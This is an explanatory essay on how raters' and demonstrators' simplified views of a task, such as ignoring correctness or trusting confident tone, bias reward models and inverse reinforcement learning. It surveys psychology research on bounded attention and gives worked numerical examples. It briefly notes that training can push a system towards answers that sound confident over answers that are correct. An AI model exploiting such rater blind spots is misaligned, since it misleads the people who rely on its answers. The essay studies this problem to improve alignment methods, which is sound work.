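# How raters' and demonstrators' simplified views of a task distort reward learning

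## Reward learning and what a simplifying rater does to it

Reward learning is a family of methods for giving an AI system a goal. Designers use it when people can tell good work from bad but can't write down the rule, as with helpful answers or considerate driving. They collect human judgments or behaviour, and an algorithm (the learner) infers a numerical score (the reward) that would explain them. Feedback givers supply this data, either as raters, who judge outputs, or as demonstrators, who perform the task themselves.

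People who give feedback simplify the task. A rater with two minutes for a long answer reads some of it closely, skims the rest and takes a few things on trust. Designers want to learn the true reward, which is the evaluation the same rater would make after taking in everything relevant under the intended criterion. The standard methods don't account for any difference between that evaluation and the rater's judgment. They treat whatever the rater overlooked as something the rater doesn't value, and a system trained on the result behaves as if the rater doesn't value it.

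### Rewards from comparisons

The simplest feedback is a choice. A rater sees a prompt and two answers, and marks the better one. To turn such marks into numbers the learner needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It holds that the log odds of preferring one option (the logarithm of the chance for it divided by the chance against) equal the difference between the two options' rewards. As a probability, with r(A) for the reward of answer A:

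P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to choose either. If A's reward is one point higher, the rater chooses A 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two points and 95% at three. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change them.

Fitting uses the formula to infer rewards from the recorded choices. The learner starts with a reward model, an adjustable function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It adjusts this model until the formula gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability. If raters split evenly between two answers, the learner treats this as evidence that the answers' rewards are nearly equal. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that raters may also split evenly when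 one answer is much better for a reason they seldom notice.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure for language models, in four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several people judged the same output, the designers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, an algorithm fits a reward model to the resulting rankings. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make outputs with high scores more likely. The reward model stands in for the rater in this last step, so training reinforces outputs that it mistakenly scores highly as strongly as outputs that deserve the same score.

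Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. But as Xing notes, it keeps the Bradley–Terry link between choices and rewards, so a rater's omissions still affect the language model. Some developers instead have a language model rank the outputs. In Constitutional AI, one version of this approach, people write the principles and a model applies them to the outputs.

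Developers of leading models still commonly use human preference judgments in 2026. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that workers hired through data platforms help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the preferences came from people or AI systems. It adds that chats on which users leave thumbs feedback may be used in training. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training material for its Gemini 3 Pro family, and Google does the same for the open Gemma 4 models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers data created by vendors and experienced professionals, and users'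 interactions with products such as ChatGPT where their settings allow it, but does not mention preference labels. Neither Anthropic's summary nor OpenAI's gives a figure for human comparisons, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much they matter relative to other training signals.

### Rewards from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning the learner observes someone acting and infers the reward that person is pursuing. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the standard form, which is Bayes' rule:

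P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

Here ζ is the recorded sequence of situations and actions, R is a candidate reward, and P(R) is how plausible that candidate was before the learner saw ζ. Most of the computation goes into P(ζ | R), the probability that a person with reward R would have acted this way. To compute it, the learner uses a description of the task, including what each action leads to, to work out how a person with reward R ought to behave. It then multiplies the probabilities of the actions the person took.

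Those probabilities usually come from the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. In this model, people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose better actions more often, and any departure from the best action is a random error. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with long-run values in place of rewards.

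Inferring a reward is more attractive than copying behaviour because a reward carries over to new situations. In an example from Rane and colleagues, a machine that infers from meals at home that somebody dislikes spinach can anticipate what that person will do in a restaurant. A mistaken inference carries over just as well. Rane and colleagues object that virtually all such methods assume people plan optimally or noisily optimally, which they do not. They propose modelling the simplified version of the task (the task construal) in which a person actually plans.

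### A rater who attends only to clarity

Suppose the true reward of an answer is its clarity plus three times its correctness. The rater cares about correctness but attends only to clarity on this job, and chooses between answers with the probabilities the Bradley–Terry formula gives when clarity is the only reward.

| Answer | Clarity | Correctness | True reward | Score on clarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
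| P | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Q's true reward is two points higher than P's, so Q should win 88% of their comparisons. This rater instead values P one point more than Q, so P wins 73%.

Suppose the learner has ideal conditions, with both features of every answer, unlimited labels, and a reward of the right form, a × clarity + b × correctness. The rater chooses P over Q 73% of the time, so P's reward must exceed Q's by one, which gives 2a − (a + b) = 1, or a − b = 1. Many weights satisfy that equation, including a = 4 and b = 3, but comparing Q with S determines which are learned. Q and S are equally clear and differ only in correctness, so the rater splits evenly between them, whereas the true reward would have given Q 95% of the choices. An even split requires equal rewards, so b = 0 and a = 1.

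Adding more pairs of answers would not change this solution. For any two answers, the rater's log odds equal the difference in clarity, which is what weights of 1 and 0 give. Because these weights match the choice frequencies exactly, no others can make the labels more probable. With a finite sample, the estimate of b would scatter around zero, and more labels would only narrow the scatter.

The fitted model would also pass the obvious test, predicting new choices by the same rater as well as any model could. But when a system trained against it moves from answers like Q to answers like P, the learned reward rises by one point while the true reward falls by two.

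Random error, by contrast, can shrink the learned weights without changing their ratio. Suppose a second rater weighs both features properly but is tired, so that the log odds are only half the true difference in reward. Q now beats P 73% of the time instead of 88%, and beats S 82% of the time instead of 95%. Solving the same two equations gives a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. Both weights are halved, so correctness still counts three times as much as clarity and the ranking is still Q, P, S. Xing proves the general case: if every comparison is weaker by one common factor (an "attention multiplier"), the fitted reward is the true reward times that factor. Designers can compensate for this kind of tiredness by buying more labels, but more labels from the clarity rater would not help because they contain no information about correctness.

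### Four ways to simplify

The clarity rater simplifies in the most basic way, by leaving out a feature they value. Because they ignore it when rating, its learned weight falls to zero.

People also leave out facts about cause and effect. Rane and colleagues describe Alice, who wants a coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food place. The learner's model of the city includes this route, and the learner assumes that Alice's does too. If the learner starts from even odds and allows a 5% chance that a person goes to the less-liked shop by a random slip, one such walk raises the probability that Alice prefers fast food to 95%, and three raise it above 99.9%. The learner gets her preference backwards even though she gave full weight to everything she values. In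 another example from Rane and colleagues, an observer who overlooks that a pedestrian is unaware of a bike lane may infer that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

A third route is guessing at what one cannot see. A rater may see an AI agent's final report but not the commands it ran, and so has to assume something about them. If the rater assumes the same about both candidates, the assumption cancels out of the difference, and the labels look just like those of someone who ignored the commands. If the assumptions differ, they push the choice towards one candidate whatever its true reward. Xing represents this push as a default term added to the log odds, which covers prior beliefs and the effects of order and format. When a rater perceives nothing of the true difference, the default term alone determines the odds. Some defaults amount to a fixed bonus for each answer, such as one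 for a familiar format. Xing shows that a Bradley–Terry reward can then fit the choices perfectly while recovering the true reward (up to scale) plus the bonus, so the quality of the fit does not reveal the distortion.

Finally, a rater may rely on an easily observed cue instead of examining available evidence that takes effort to check. Xing names fluency, length, format and confidence as surface features that are easy to check. Suppose the clarity rater decides to consider correctness too, but judges it by tone because confident answers are usually right. This rater's score is clarity plus three times confidence. A learner with all three features will assign weights of 1 to clarity, 3 to confidence and 0 to correctness. The resulting rankings may look tolerable while confidence and correctness are correlated. Training is likely to weaken this correlation, since sounding confident is generally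 easier than being correct.

Guessing and relying on a cue can overlap. A rater who presumes that an unverifiable claim is true because it sounds confident is doing both. The distinction still matters because raters need different help in each case. A rater who guesses needs more evidence, whereas a rater who relies on a cue already has the evidence and needs time, or a reason, to examine it.

### Different values

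A rater might also ignore correctness because it does not matter to them, as when judging nonsense verse, in which case zero is the right weight. This rater's labels would match the clarity rater's exactly, so the learner cannot tell the two apart. If somebody pointed out the error in answer P, the rater who had simplified would switch to Q and the rater with different values would stay with P, but ordinary comparison data do not record that response.

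Whether a departure counts as a mistake also depends on whose criterion the designers want raters to apply. Coyne contrasts two projects from 2022 that differed on this. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A rater who puts clarity above correctness is wrong in a project like InstructGPT if the researchers put correctness first, but the same choice could be a legitimate opinion where raters may interpret the criterion themselves. Coyne suspects that the low agreement often found among raters is partly due to instructions that leave them unsure whose standard to apply.

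Disagreement among raters is a poor guide to whether they are simplifying the task. Coyne argues that designers can treat disagreement as statistical noise if they want to reproduce their own preferences, but that the spread of opinion is part of the result if they want to learn what a population thinks. But raters who all skip the same check can agree closely, and hiring more of them leaves the weight on correctness at zero. Comparing their labels with the designers' own would expose the omission only if the designers had made the check themselves.

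## What psychology shows about how people simplify tasks

Economists in the early 1950s usually modelled a decision as a search through every available option for the best one. Herbert Simon objected that people lack both the information and the computing power for such a search, and in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) he described simpler procedures that people could carry out. This view is usually called bounded rationality. Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper, traces the phrase to Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*.

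One of these procedures requires only an aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. The person examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches the boundary. Simon later called this satisficing. His example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and would find both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory. The seller would presumably prefer $25,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may arrive one after another, so the seller has to accept or refuse the $16,000 without knowing whether a better offer will follow.

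Raters can satisfice too. If a rater's standard is "no obvious mistake" and both answers meet it, the rater has no further reason to prefer either and may choose whichever came first. A satisficing rater stops there, even though reading further might reveal that one answer is far better.

### Rules that use few cues

Satisficing saves effort by limiting how many options a person examines, while other rules limit how many facts, or cues, the person consults about each option. Take-the-best, which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996, is a rule for choosing between two options. The person ranks the cues by how reliably they point to the better option, checks them in that order, and stops at the first cue on which the options differ.

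Suppose a rater compares answers to a question about a household budget. The true reward is one point for using the requested layout, one for naming a source and three for getting the total right.

| Answer | Requested layout | Names a source | Correct total | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| K | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| L | no | yes | yes | 4 |

This rater follows take-the-best, except that they order the checks by speed instead of reliability, looking at layout first, then source, then total. J and K have the same layout, so the rater looks for a source, finds one only in J, and chooses J. J also beats L on layout alone. J wins both comparisons even though it is the answer with the wrong total, because the rater never gets as far as checking totals.

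The total does decide the choice when two answers match on layout and source. A learner with enough pairs of every kind will therefore give correctness a positive weight, but a smaller one than it gives layout or source. So a rater can badly distort a learned reward without ignoring any feature.

Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) works with any number of options. The person picks a desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. If the chances of picking layout, source and total are in the ratio 1:1:3, as in the true reward, J survives only 10% of the time. If the layout draws the rater's attention and the ratio becomes 3:1:1, J survives 45% of the time, even though the rater's values haven't changed.

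### Ignored attributes in choice experiments

Economists have faced the same problem when estimating what people would pay for things without a market price, such as a quieter street. In a choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ on a few listed attributes, usually including price. The analyst fits a weight to each attribute, much as a learner fits a reward model, and divides an attribute's weight by the weight on price to get willingness to pay.

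Some respondents ignore one or more attributes, which economists call attribute non-attendance. Ignoring the price can badly distort estimates of what the other attributes are worth. Suppose quiet has a weight of 1 and each euro a weight of 0.2, so quiet is worth 5 euros. If enough respondents ignore the price to halve its fitted weight, the estimated value of quiet doubles to 10 euros, even though nobody values it more.

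Analysts can ask respondents which attributes they ignored, or fit a statistical model in which some respondents give an attribute zero weight. David Hensher, John Rose and William Greene took the first approach in 2005 and found that allowing for the ignored attributes changed their estimates of willingness to pay. But people don't always report their own attention accurately. Stephane Hess and Hensher found in 2010 that some respondents who said they had ignored an attribute still responded to it, though more weakly.

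Neither approach explains why a weight is zero. A respondent who ignores the price may be saving effort or be rich enough not to care about it. Reward learning has the same ambiguity between simplification and different values, but its researchers have far less practice at looking for it.

### Paying for information

The rules above describe how people might simplify a task, but they don't help much to predict which rule someone will use. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, criticize research on mental shortcuts in general for the same problem. Psychologists have a long list of shortcuts, and it is hard to know which will dominate in a new setting. Ho and Griffiths see more promise in resource rationality, the theory that people maximize expected utility after accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes.

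Rational inattention, a theory developed by the economist Christopher Sims, holds that people stop gathering information when the next piece would take more time and effort than it is worth to them. Suppose a rater values the effort of checking a citation at 50 cents. The rater expects a 10% chance that the check will change the choice, and a better choice is worth $2 in bonuses and professional pride. The check is then worth only 20 cents to the rater, who skips it. The designers might be willing to pay $50 for the right label, but this affects the rater's decision only if the rater receives some of that value.

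There is decent evidence that people limit their mental effort in roughly this way when they plan. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, define the best planning strategy as the one that maximizes the expected utility of the resulting plan minus a penalty for each mental operation. They used mouse-tracking to follow people's planning in environments that rewarded different strategies, such as searching backwards from the goal. People adapted to each environment, and a model based on this definition explained their behaviour better than flexible combinations of familiar heuristics in seven of the eight environments. People also departed from the model systematically, and the researchers could not identify why. Prystawski and colleagues (2020) had people manage a simulated farm and found that models with limited attention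 or limited planning predicted their behaviour substantially better than a model without those limits.

### Value-guided construal

These theories mostly concern how much people think or how many facts they gather. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) addresses which parts of a task people represent. Its theory, value-guided construal, has two nested steps. A person picks a construal c, a subset of the cause-and-effect relationships in the task, and then works out the best plan, π_c, for that simplified task.

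In a living room, one such relationship is that pulling the coffee table moves it, and another is that the couch stops anyone who walks into it. A person whose construal omits the couch may plan to pull the table backwards, and will stumble when carrying out the plan. The theory therefore scores a plan by how it does in the real room. The value of representation, VOR, is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

U(π_c) is the utility of the plan in the real task. C(c) is the mental effort the construal requires, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of relationships it includes.

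A small maze illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each step loses the player one point, obstacle A blocks the shortest route, the route around A takes 12 steps, and obstacle B is in a far corner.

| Obstacles in the construal | Result in the real maze | U | C | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stuck against A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| B | Stuck against A | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A | Arrives in 12 steps | −12 | 1 | −13 |
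| A and B | Arrives in 12 steps | −12 | 2 | −14 |

Ho and colleagues discount each later step by 1%, so being stuck forever loses 100 points. The 12-step figure leaves out the discount for simplicity. The best construal includes only A. In a companion article for general readers, Ho suggests a quick test for such cases, asking whether the best route would change if the obstacle disappeared.

The model allows for suboptimal construals. It makes the probability of each construal proportional to e^(VOR/0.1), so a one-point advantage in VOR makes a construal about 22,000 times as likely. The chance that a person represents a given obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it. Seven obstacles give 128 possible construals, and Ho and colleagues computed the value of every one. They claim that people end up with roughly the construals such a calculation would select,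 not that people perform the calculation.

### The maze experiments

Ho and colleagues tested these predictions online. Participants moved a blue dot through an 11-by-11 grid to a goal, past a fixed black cross in the centre and seven blue obstacles that changed from maze to maze. After each maze, they saw it again with each obstacle highlighted in turn, and for each one they answered the question "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" on an eight-point scale.

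In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated 12 mazes. They reported greater awareness of the obstacles that the model was more likely to include. A rise of one standard deviation in the predicted probability went with a rise of 0.13 in reported awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1. People could have become aware of an obstacle while moving rather than while planning, so a second experiment with 162 people hid the obstacles after the first step. Half the trials also ended after two steps and went straight to the questions. The relationship was slightly weaker but still clear, at 0.12 on full trials and 0.11 on shortened ones.

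A third experiment, with 156 people, used obstacles that mattered to the plan but lay far from the best route. In the lecture *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho compares them to a truck blocking a distant bridge. The driver never goes near the truck only because they took it into account. Half the participants got a memory test instead of the awareness question. They saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to pick the real one. A rise of one standard deviation in the model's prediction nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

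The planners might still have remembered whatever stood out in the picture. Ho and colleagues tested this with two control groups of new participants. One group saw the same pictures for as long as the planners had studied them, but watched for a red dot. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a planner's route, so they moved without planning. The model still helped to predict what the planners remembered after Ho and colleagues accounted for what both control groups remembered.

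Finally, 167 people planned in the original mazes and 179 in the third experiment's mazes. In both groups, each obstacle was hidden until the person moved the mouse over it. When the model's prediction for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a person revealed it were at least twice as high.

This is strong evidence that people represent some parts of a maze and neglect others depending on their plan, but weaker evidence for value-guided construal as the theory of how they choose. Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten other predictors. An obstacle's distance from the route predicted awareness better than value-guided construal did on all three awareness measures from the first two experiments. Value-guided construal was the most useful predictor on the remaining measures, including recall and mouse movements.

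Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, raise a more basic difficulty. Finding the exact value of a construal requires trying its plan in the full task, which takes more work than representing everything from the start. In their alternative, a person begins with an almost empty mental picture, imagines moving along a route, and adds an obstacle only on running into it. The person may forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while. This model fitted the computer-mouse data of Ho and colleagues considerably better than the construal model did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 against 0.65 and 0.74. The two models fitted the recall data almost equally well.

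Chen and colleagues then designed a task for which the theories make different predictions. People predicted which of five buckets a falling ball would land in, and afterwards had to remember where objects had been. Some objects were sure to deflect the ball but made no difference to which bucket it landed in. Others made a large difference, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better, whereas value-guided construal implies they should remember the second kind better. Its predictions correlated with recall at −0.65, and the rival model's at 0.84.

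I would expect this result to matter for feedback if it holds more widely, since people

 may overlook something decisive simply because their own line of thought never runs into it.

### Attention and habit

The layout of a task also affects what people include. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed two of the maze datasets and tested 35 more people in a laboratory, using an eye-tracker to check that they kept looking at the centre. People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of those next to it, relevant or not. They also paid less attention to relevant obstacles among irrelevant ones than the theory predicts.

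To capture this, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues averaged each obstacle's predicted probability with those of its neighbours within three squares, as if attention were a spotlight. This improved the fit in all three datasets. They also found that awareness reports agreed closely with recall and fairly closely with mouse movements, which gives some reassurance about the reports, since they rely on introspection.

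Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues also found that participants finished faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the ideal construal, which does not fit well with the idea that this construal helps people perform. They suspect that other factors, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side of the maze, affect both construal and speed. The task was also easy, with people solving 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds, which left little room for a poor construal to hurt performance.

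Habit can hurt performance even in easy tasks. In a classic problem from the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to mount a lit candle on a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf, but many people see the box only as a container. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, explain such failures by adding a second penalty to the theory, for the effort of switching from one kind of construal to another.

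They tested this with mazes whose blocks had notches in them. In the 12 training mazes, some participants had no use for the notches and could treat each block as solid. In the eight test mazes, a notch could serve as a shortcut. People who had learned to ignore the notches tended to keep ignoring them, even when this meant a worse route. Across two experiments, with 377 and 294 participants, a model with both costs explained people's good routes, bad routes and reaction times. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Ho compares the blocks to buildings in a city. Pedestrians stop considering whether they could walk through a building because they rarely gain anything by doing so.

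Similar habits appear in reasoning. Probability problems are usually easier when stated as counts, such as 8 people in 1,000. But in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026), Weber and colleagues observed many participants converting the counts back into probabilities, the format they already knew, and losing the benefit. An experienced rater might likewise apply a checklist made for one kind of output to another kind that has different problems, though these studies did not test raters.

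### From planning a route to judging one

People in the maze experiments did not evaluate anyone else's work, and a construal that is good enough for acting can mislead a judge. In the small maze, the planner could safely leave out obstacle B because no good route went near it, but a route proposed by someone else may run into it. Suppose one person proposes a clear route of 14 steps and another proposes a route of 13 steps that is blocked by B. A judge who still has only obstacle A in mind sees two workable routes and values the shorter one a point more. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this judge chooses the blocked route 73% of the time.

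Under value-guided construal, a judge need not keep the planner's construal. If the judge's payoff depends on spotting blocked routes, U in the formula changes and B becomes worth representing. A planner who overlooks a relevant obstacle gets stuck and finds out at once, but a rater who overlooks a false claim usually submits the label and moves on to the next pair. Because U depends on what the judge stands to gain, the theory predicts that a rater whose labels no one checks will represent only enough of the task to finish it.

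The theory also covers only some of the omissions that matter for reward learning. Ho and colleagues assume that a construal simplifies cause and effect but leaves the person's utilities unchanged. This fits someone who doesn't know about a route or forgets that an action has a side effect, but it doesn't directly cover a rater who sees that an answer is unclear or incorrect and gives that feature no weight. The choice experiments are closer to that case, since respondents have all the attributes in front of them and only have to weigh them. However, those attributes come in a short, labelled list, whereas a rater has to find the errors in a page of text.

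These findings apply more directly to demonstrators, who plan and act much as the maze participants did. The theory is mildly reassuring here, because a person with an ideal construal omits mainly what makes little difference to the plan's success, and so should behave much like somebody who considered everything. The risk comes from departures from the ideal, such as old habits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver from southern California who has learned to pay little attention to ice. The people who walked past useful notches are a real case, and a learner that assumed they had noticed the notches would have to conclude that they preferred the long way round.

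## Theory: inferring rewards from demonstrators who plan in a simplified task

Rane and colleagues propose that the learner infer the demonstrator's construal, the simplified version of the task they plan in, along with the reward. When someone walks past a useful notch, the learner can then consider that the person may not have noticed it, rather than having to conclude that they prefer the longer route.

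### Inferring the reward and the construal together

Let T be the true dynamics of the task, meaning what each action leads to, and T̃ the simplified dynamics with which the demonstrator plans. Bayes' rule then applies to pairs of a reward and a construal:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

For each pair (R, T̃), the learner works out how a person who wanted R and believed T̃ would act, and how probable that makes the record ζ. Summing over all pairs that share a reward gives the probability of that reward.

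Alice again prefers the bakery but doesn't know she can walk through an unlocked building. Suppose the learner sees three walks. On the first, both shops open onto the street and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the only way to the bakery is through the building, and she goes to the fast-food place. As before, the learner allows a 5% chance that Alice will slip and pick the shop she likes less when she thinks she can reach both. All four pairs start out equally likely.

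| Alice prefers | Knows about the building | Probability of the three walks | Probability of the pair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Bakery | no | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.950 | 90.7% |
| Fast food | yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 | 4.3% |
| Fast food | no | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.050 | 4.8% |

This learner gives the bakery a 91% chance of being Alice's favourite. A standard learner uses only the two rows in which Alice knows about the building, and from the same three walks it gives a 95% chance that she prefers fast food.

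Without the first walk, the joint learner would put the chance that Alice prefers the bakery at only 35%. No number of walks like the other two could raise it above 50%, because if Alice doesn't know about the building, she goes to the fast-food place whichever shop she prefers. Joint inference keeps the learner from becoming confident and wrong, but the learner can find out what Alice wants only from a task in which her omission doesn't matter.

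Rane and colleagues tested the idea in three mazes with notched blocks, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Four simulated demonstrators provided the paths, one for each combination of preferred goal and whether the demonstrator noticed the notches. The critical demonstrator preferred pink but didn't notice the notches, so it could reach pink in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard learner confidently inferred that this demonstrator preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred pink. When demonstrators did notice the notches, the two learners did equally well.

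The demonstration is clean, but the problem is very small. The learner had to pick one of two favourites and one of two construals, and one of the four combinations was always exactly right. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings contain countless more features a person might overlook, and that a hard-coded list of construals would not be enough there.

They also showed replays of the same paths to 100 people. Each participant answered two true-or-false questions about each walker: whether the walker realized that notches were passable, and whether the walker preferred pink to yellow.

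| Simulated walker | Participants who inferred the right favourite |
|---|---|
| Notices notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Doesn't notice notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Notices notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't notice notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

The participants were observers, so the study doesn't show how real demonstrators behave. It does show that people can infer a walker's preferred goal despite a misleading path, although the walker who misled the standard learner also misled 30% of them. Their answers correlated with the joint learner's at 0.97 and with the standard learner's at 0.76, but each correlation rests on four walkers. The instructions also helped a good deal. They warned participants that notches can be hard to see and that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and said that every walker goes to the preferred goal if it seems accessible. Participants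 therefore didn't have to think of an overlooked passage themselves.

### How large can the loss be?

Rane and colleagues give a limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × error

The gap is the difference in value, on the true task, between what a learner does with and without modeling the construal. R_max is the largest reward or penalty available in one step. The discount γ is the weight of a reward that comes one step later, relative to an immediate one. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the outcome probabilities under T and T̃, for the situation and action where that sum is largest.

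With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 90 times the error. The total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the gap cannot exceed 20. If the demonstrator completely misses a single passage, stepping forward always leaves the person in place in the construal, but in the real task it always leads through the passage. The probabilities of these two outcomes each differ by 1, so the error is 2 and the limit is 180, nine times the largest possible gap.

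The formula's limit is informative only when the error is below about 0.22. With two outcomes, this means misjudging their probabilities by less than about 11 percentage points. Leaving something out of a construal usually causes a much larger error. The formula also uses the worst error anywhere in the task, so a missed passage in a corner nobody visits counts as much as one on the main route. The limit allows for serious harm, but designers can't use it to predict how much to expect.

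The formula comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), where it is proved for a demonstrator who really does act in a different environment from the learner, such as by driving a car with different technical characteristics. Alice acts in the same city as the learner but is mistaken about it. This difference doesn't matter if she fails to notice a passage, because she never tries the door, and her walk looks just like one through a city where the door is locked. But a driver who overlooks ice will skid on it, so the record will differ from what the same plan would have produced on a dry road, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

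Both papers call the limit tight. Viano and colleagues support this with an example containing a starting point, a good place that earns 1 point per step and a bad place that loses 1 point per step. In the learner's world, one action leads to the good place and the other to the bad one. In the demonstrator's world, the first action can also lead to the bad place. If it always does, the demonstrator can only end up in the bad place, and a learner that tries to match the places in the demonstrator's record goes there too, even though it could have reached the good one. At a discount of 0.9, the learner loses 18 points. This is a tenth of what the formula allows but close to the maximum possible loss of 20, so a mismatch in dynamics can do nearly as much damage as possible.

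### Estimating what a driver ignores

Banerjee and colleagues assume instead that the learner knows the reward, and ask whether it can work out from a person's actions what that person tends to overlook. They call this problem attention-aware inverse planning.

They build on value-guided construal, adding a bias term H to the value of representation, VOR, of each construal C:

P(C) ∝ e^(VOR(C) + H(C))

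H(C) = λ_ice × (ice patches in C) + λ_cone × (cones in C) + λ_parked × (parked cars in C)

A negative λ makes a person likely to ignore that kind of object, whatever the consequences, and a positive λ makes them likely to include it even when it doesn't matter.

Banerjee and colleagues built a simple driving grid in which reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive. On ice, the car slips sideways 40% of the time. Suppose one ice patch lies between two cones and another between two parked cars. Overlooking the first loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. Overlooking the second loses 0.4 × 200 = 80, because a crash also forfeits the goal. Including a patch in the construal takes one point of effort. Leaving aside the small cost of steering round the ice, the net advantage of including each patch is:

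| Bias λ_ice | Patch between cones | Patch between parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 80 − 1 = 79 |
| −10 | 4 − 1 − 10 = −7 | 80 − 1 − 10 = 69 |
| −100 | 4 − 1 − 100 = −97 | 80 − 1 − 100 = −21 |

A driver will almost certainly notice a patch if its number is well above zero and overlook it if the number is well below. So the unbiased driver avoids both patches, the moderately biased one drives over the first, and the strongly biased one drives over both. Banerjee and colleagues' own example shows the same pattern, with the simulated driver crossing only the first patch at a bias of −10, but crossing both and risking hitting the parked cars at −100.

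To estimate the biases, the learner looks for the λ values that make the recorded driving most likely. For each candidate set of values, it calculates this likelihood by taking every possible construal, multiplying the probability that a driver with those biases would form it by the probability that a driver with that construal would drive as recorded, and adding up the results.

Banerjee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated drivers with random biases between −50 and 50, each of whom completed 125 drives across 25 scenes. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well but did worse on parked cars, which are the most dangerous to ignore. As the table shows, when overlooking something loses 80 points or more, drivers with biases of −40 and +40 will both notice it. They drive the same way, so their actions contain almost no information about which bias they have.

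In a sense this is harmless, because a bias that never changes what a driver does can't mislead a learner that only sees the driving. The bias would cause problems if designers used the estimate in a new setting with lower stakes, where it would change the driver's behaviour.

In a test by Banerjee and colleagues, a standard learner with no theory of attention did not reproduce the behaviour of a driver who ignores ice by treating that driver as one who likes ice. The demonstrations were 100 drives by a simulated driver with an ice bias of −10. They gave the learner the true reward and let it fit a bonus for ice between cones, the discount and the amount of random error. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted one mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A separate bonus for each patch might have fitted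 better, but it would not help predict how the driver handles ice on any other road.

The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded real-world driving, where it recovered three biases about the motion of other vehicles from 12 minutes of driving per driver. The other vehicles followed recorded human trajectories, but the 215 drivers whose biases the method estimated were again simulated, and each of their construals contained just one other vehicle. Rane and colleagues infer rewards and construals from a very short list of each. Banerjee and colleagues handle richer scenes but take the reward as known. Neither group has shown that a learner can infer both rewards and construals from the behaviour of real people.

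### How accurate must the model of the demonstrator be?

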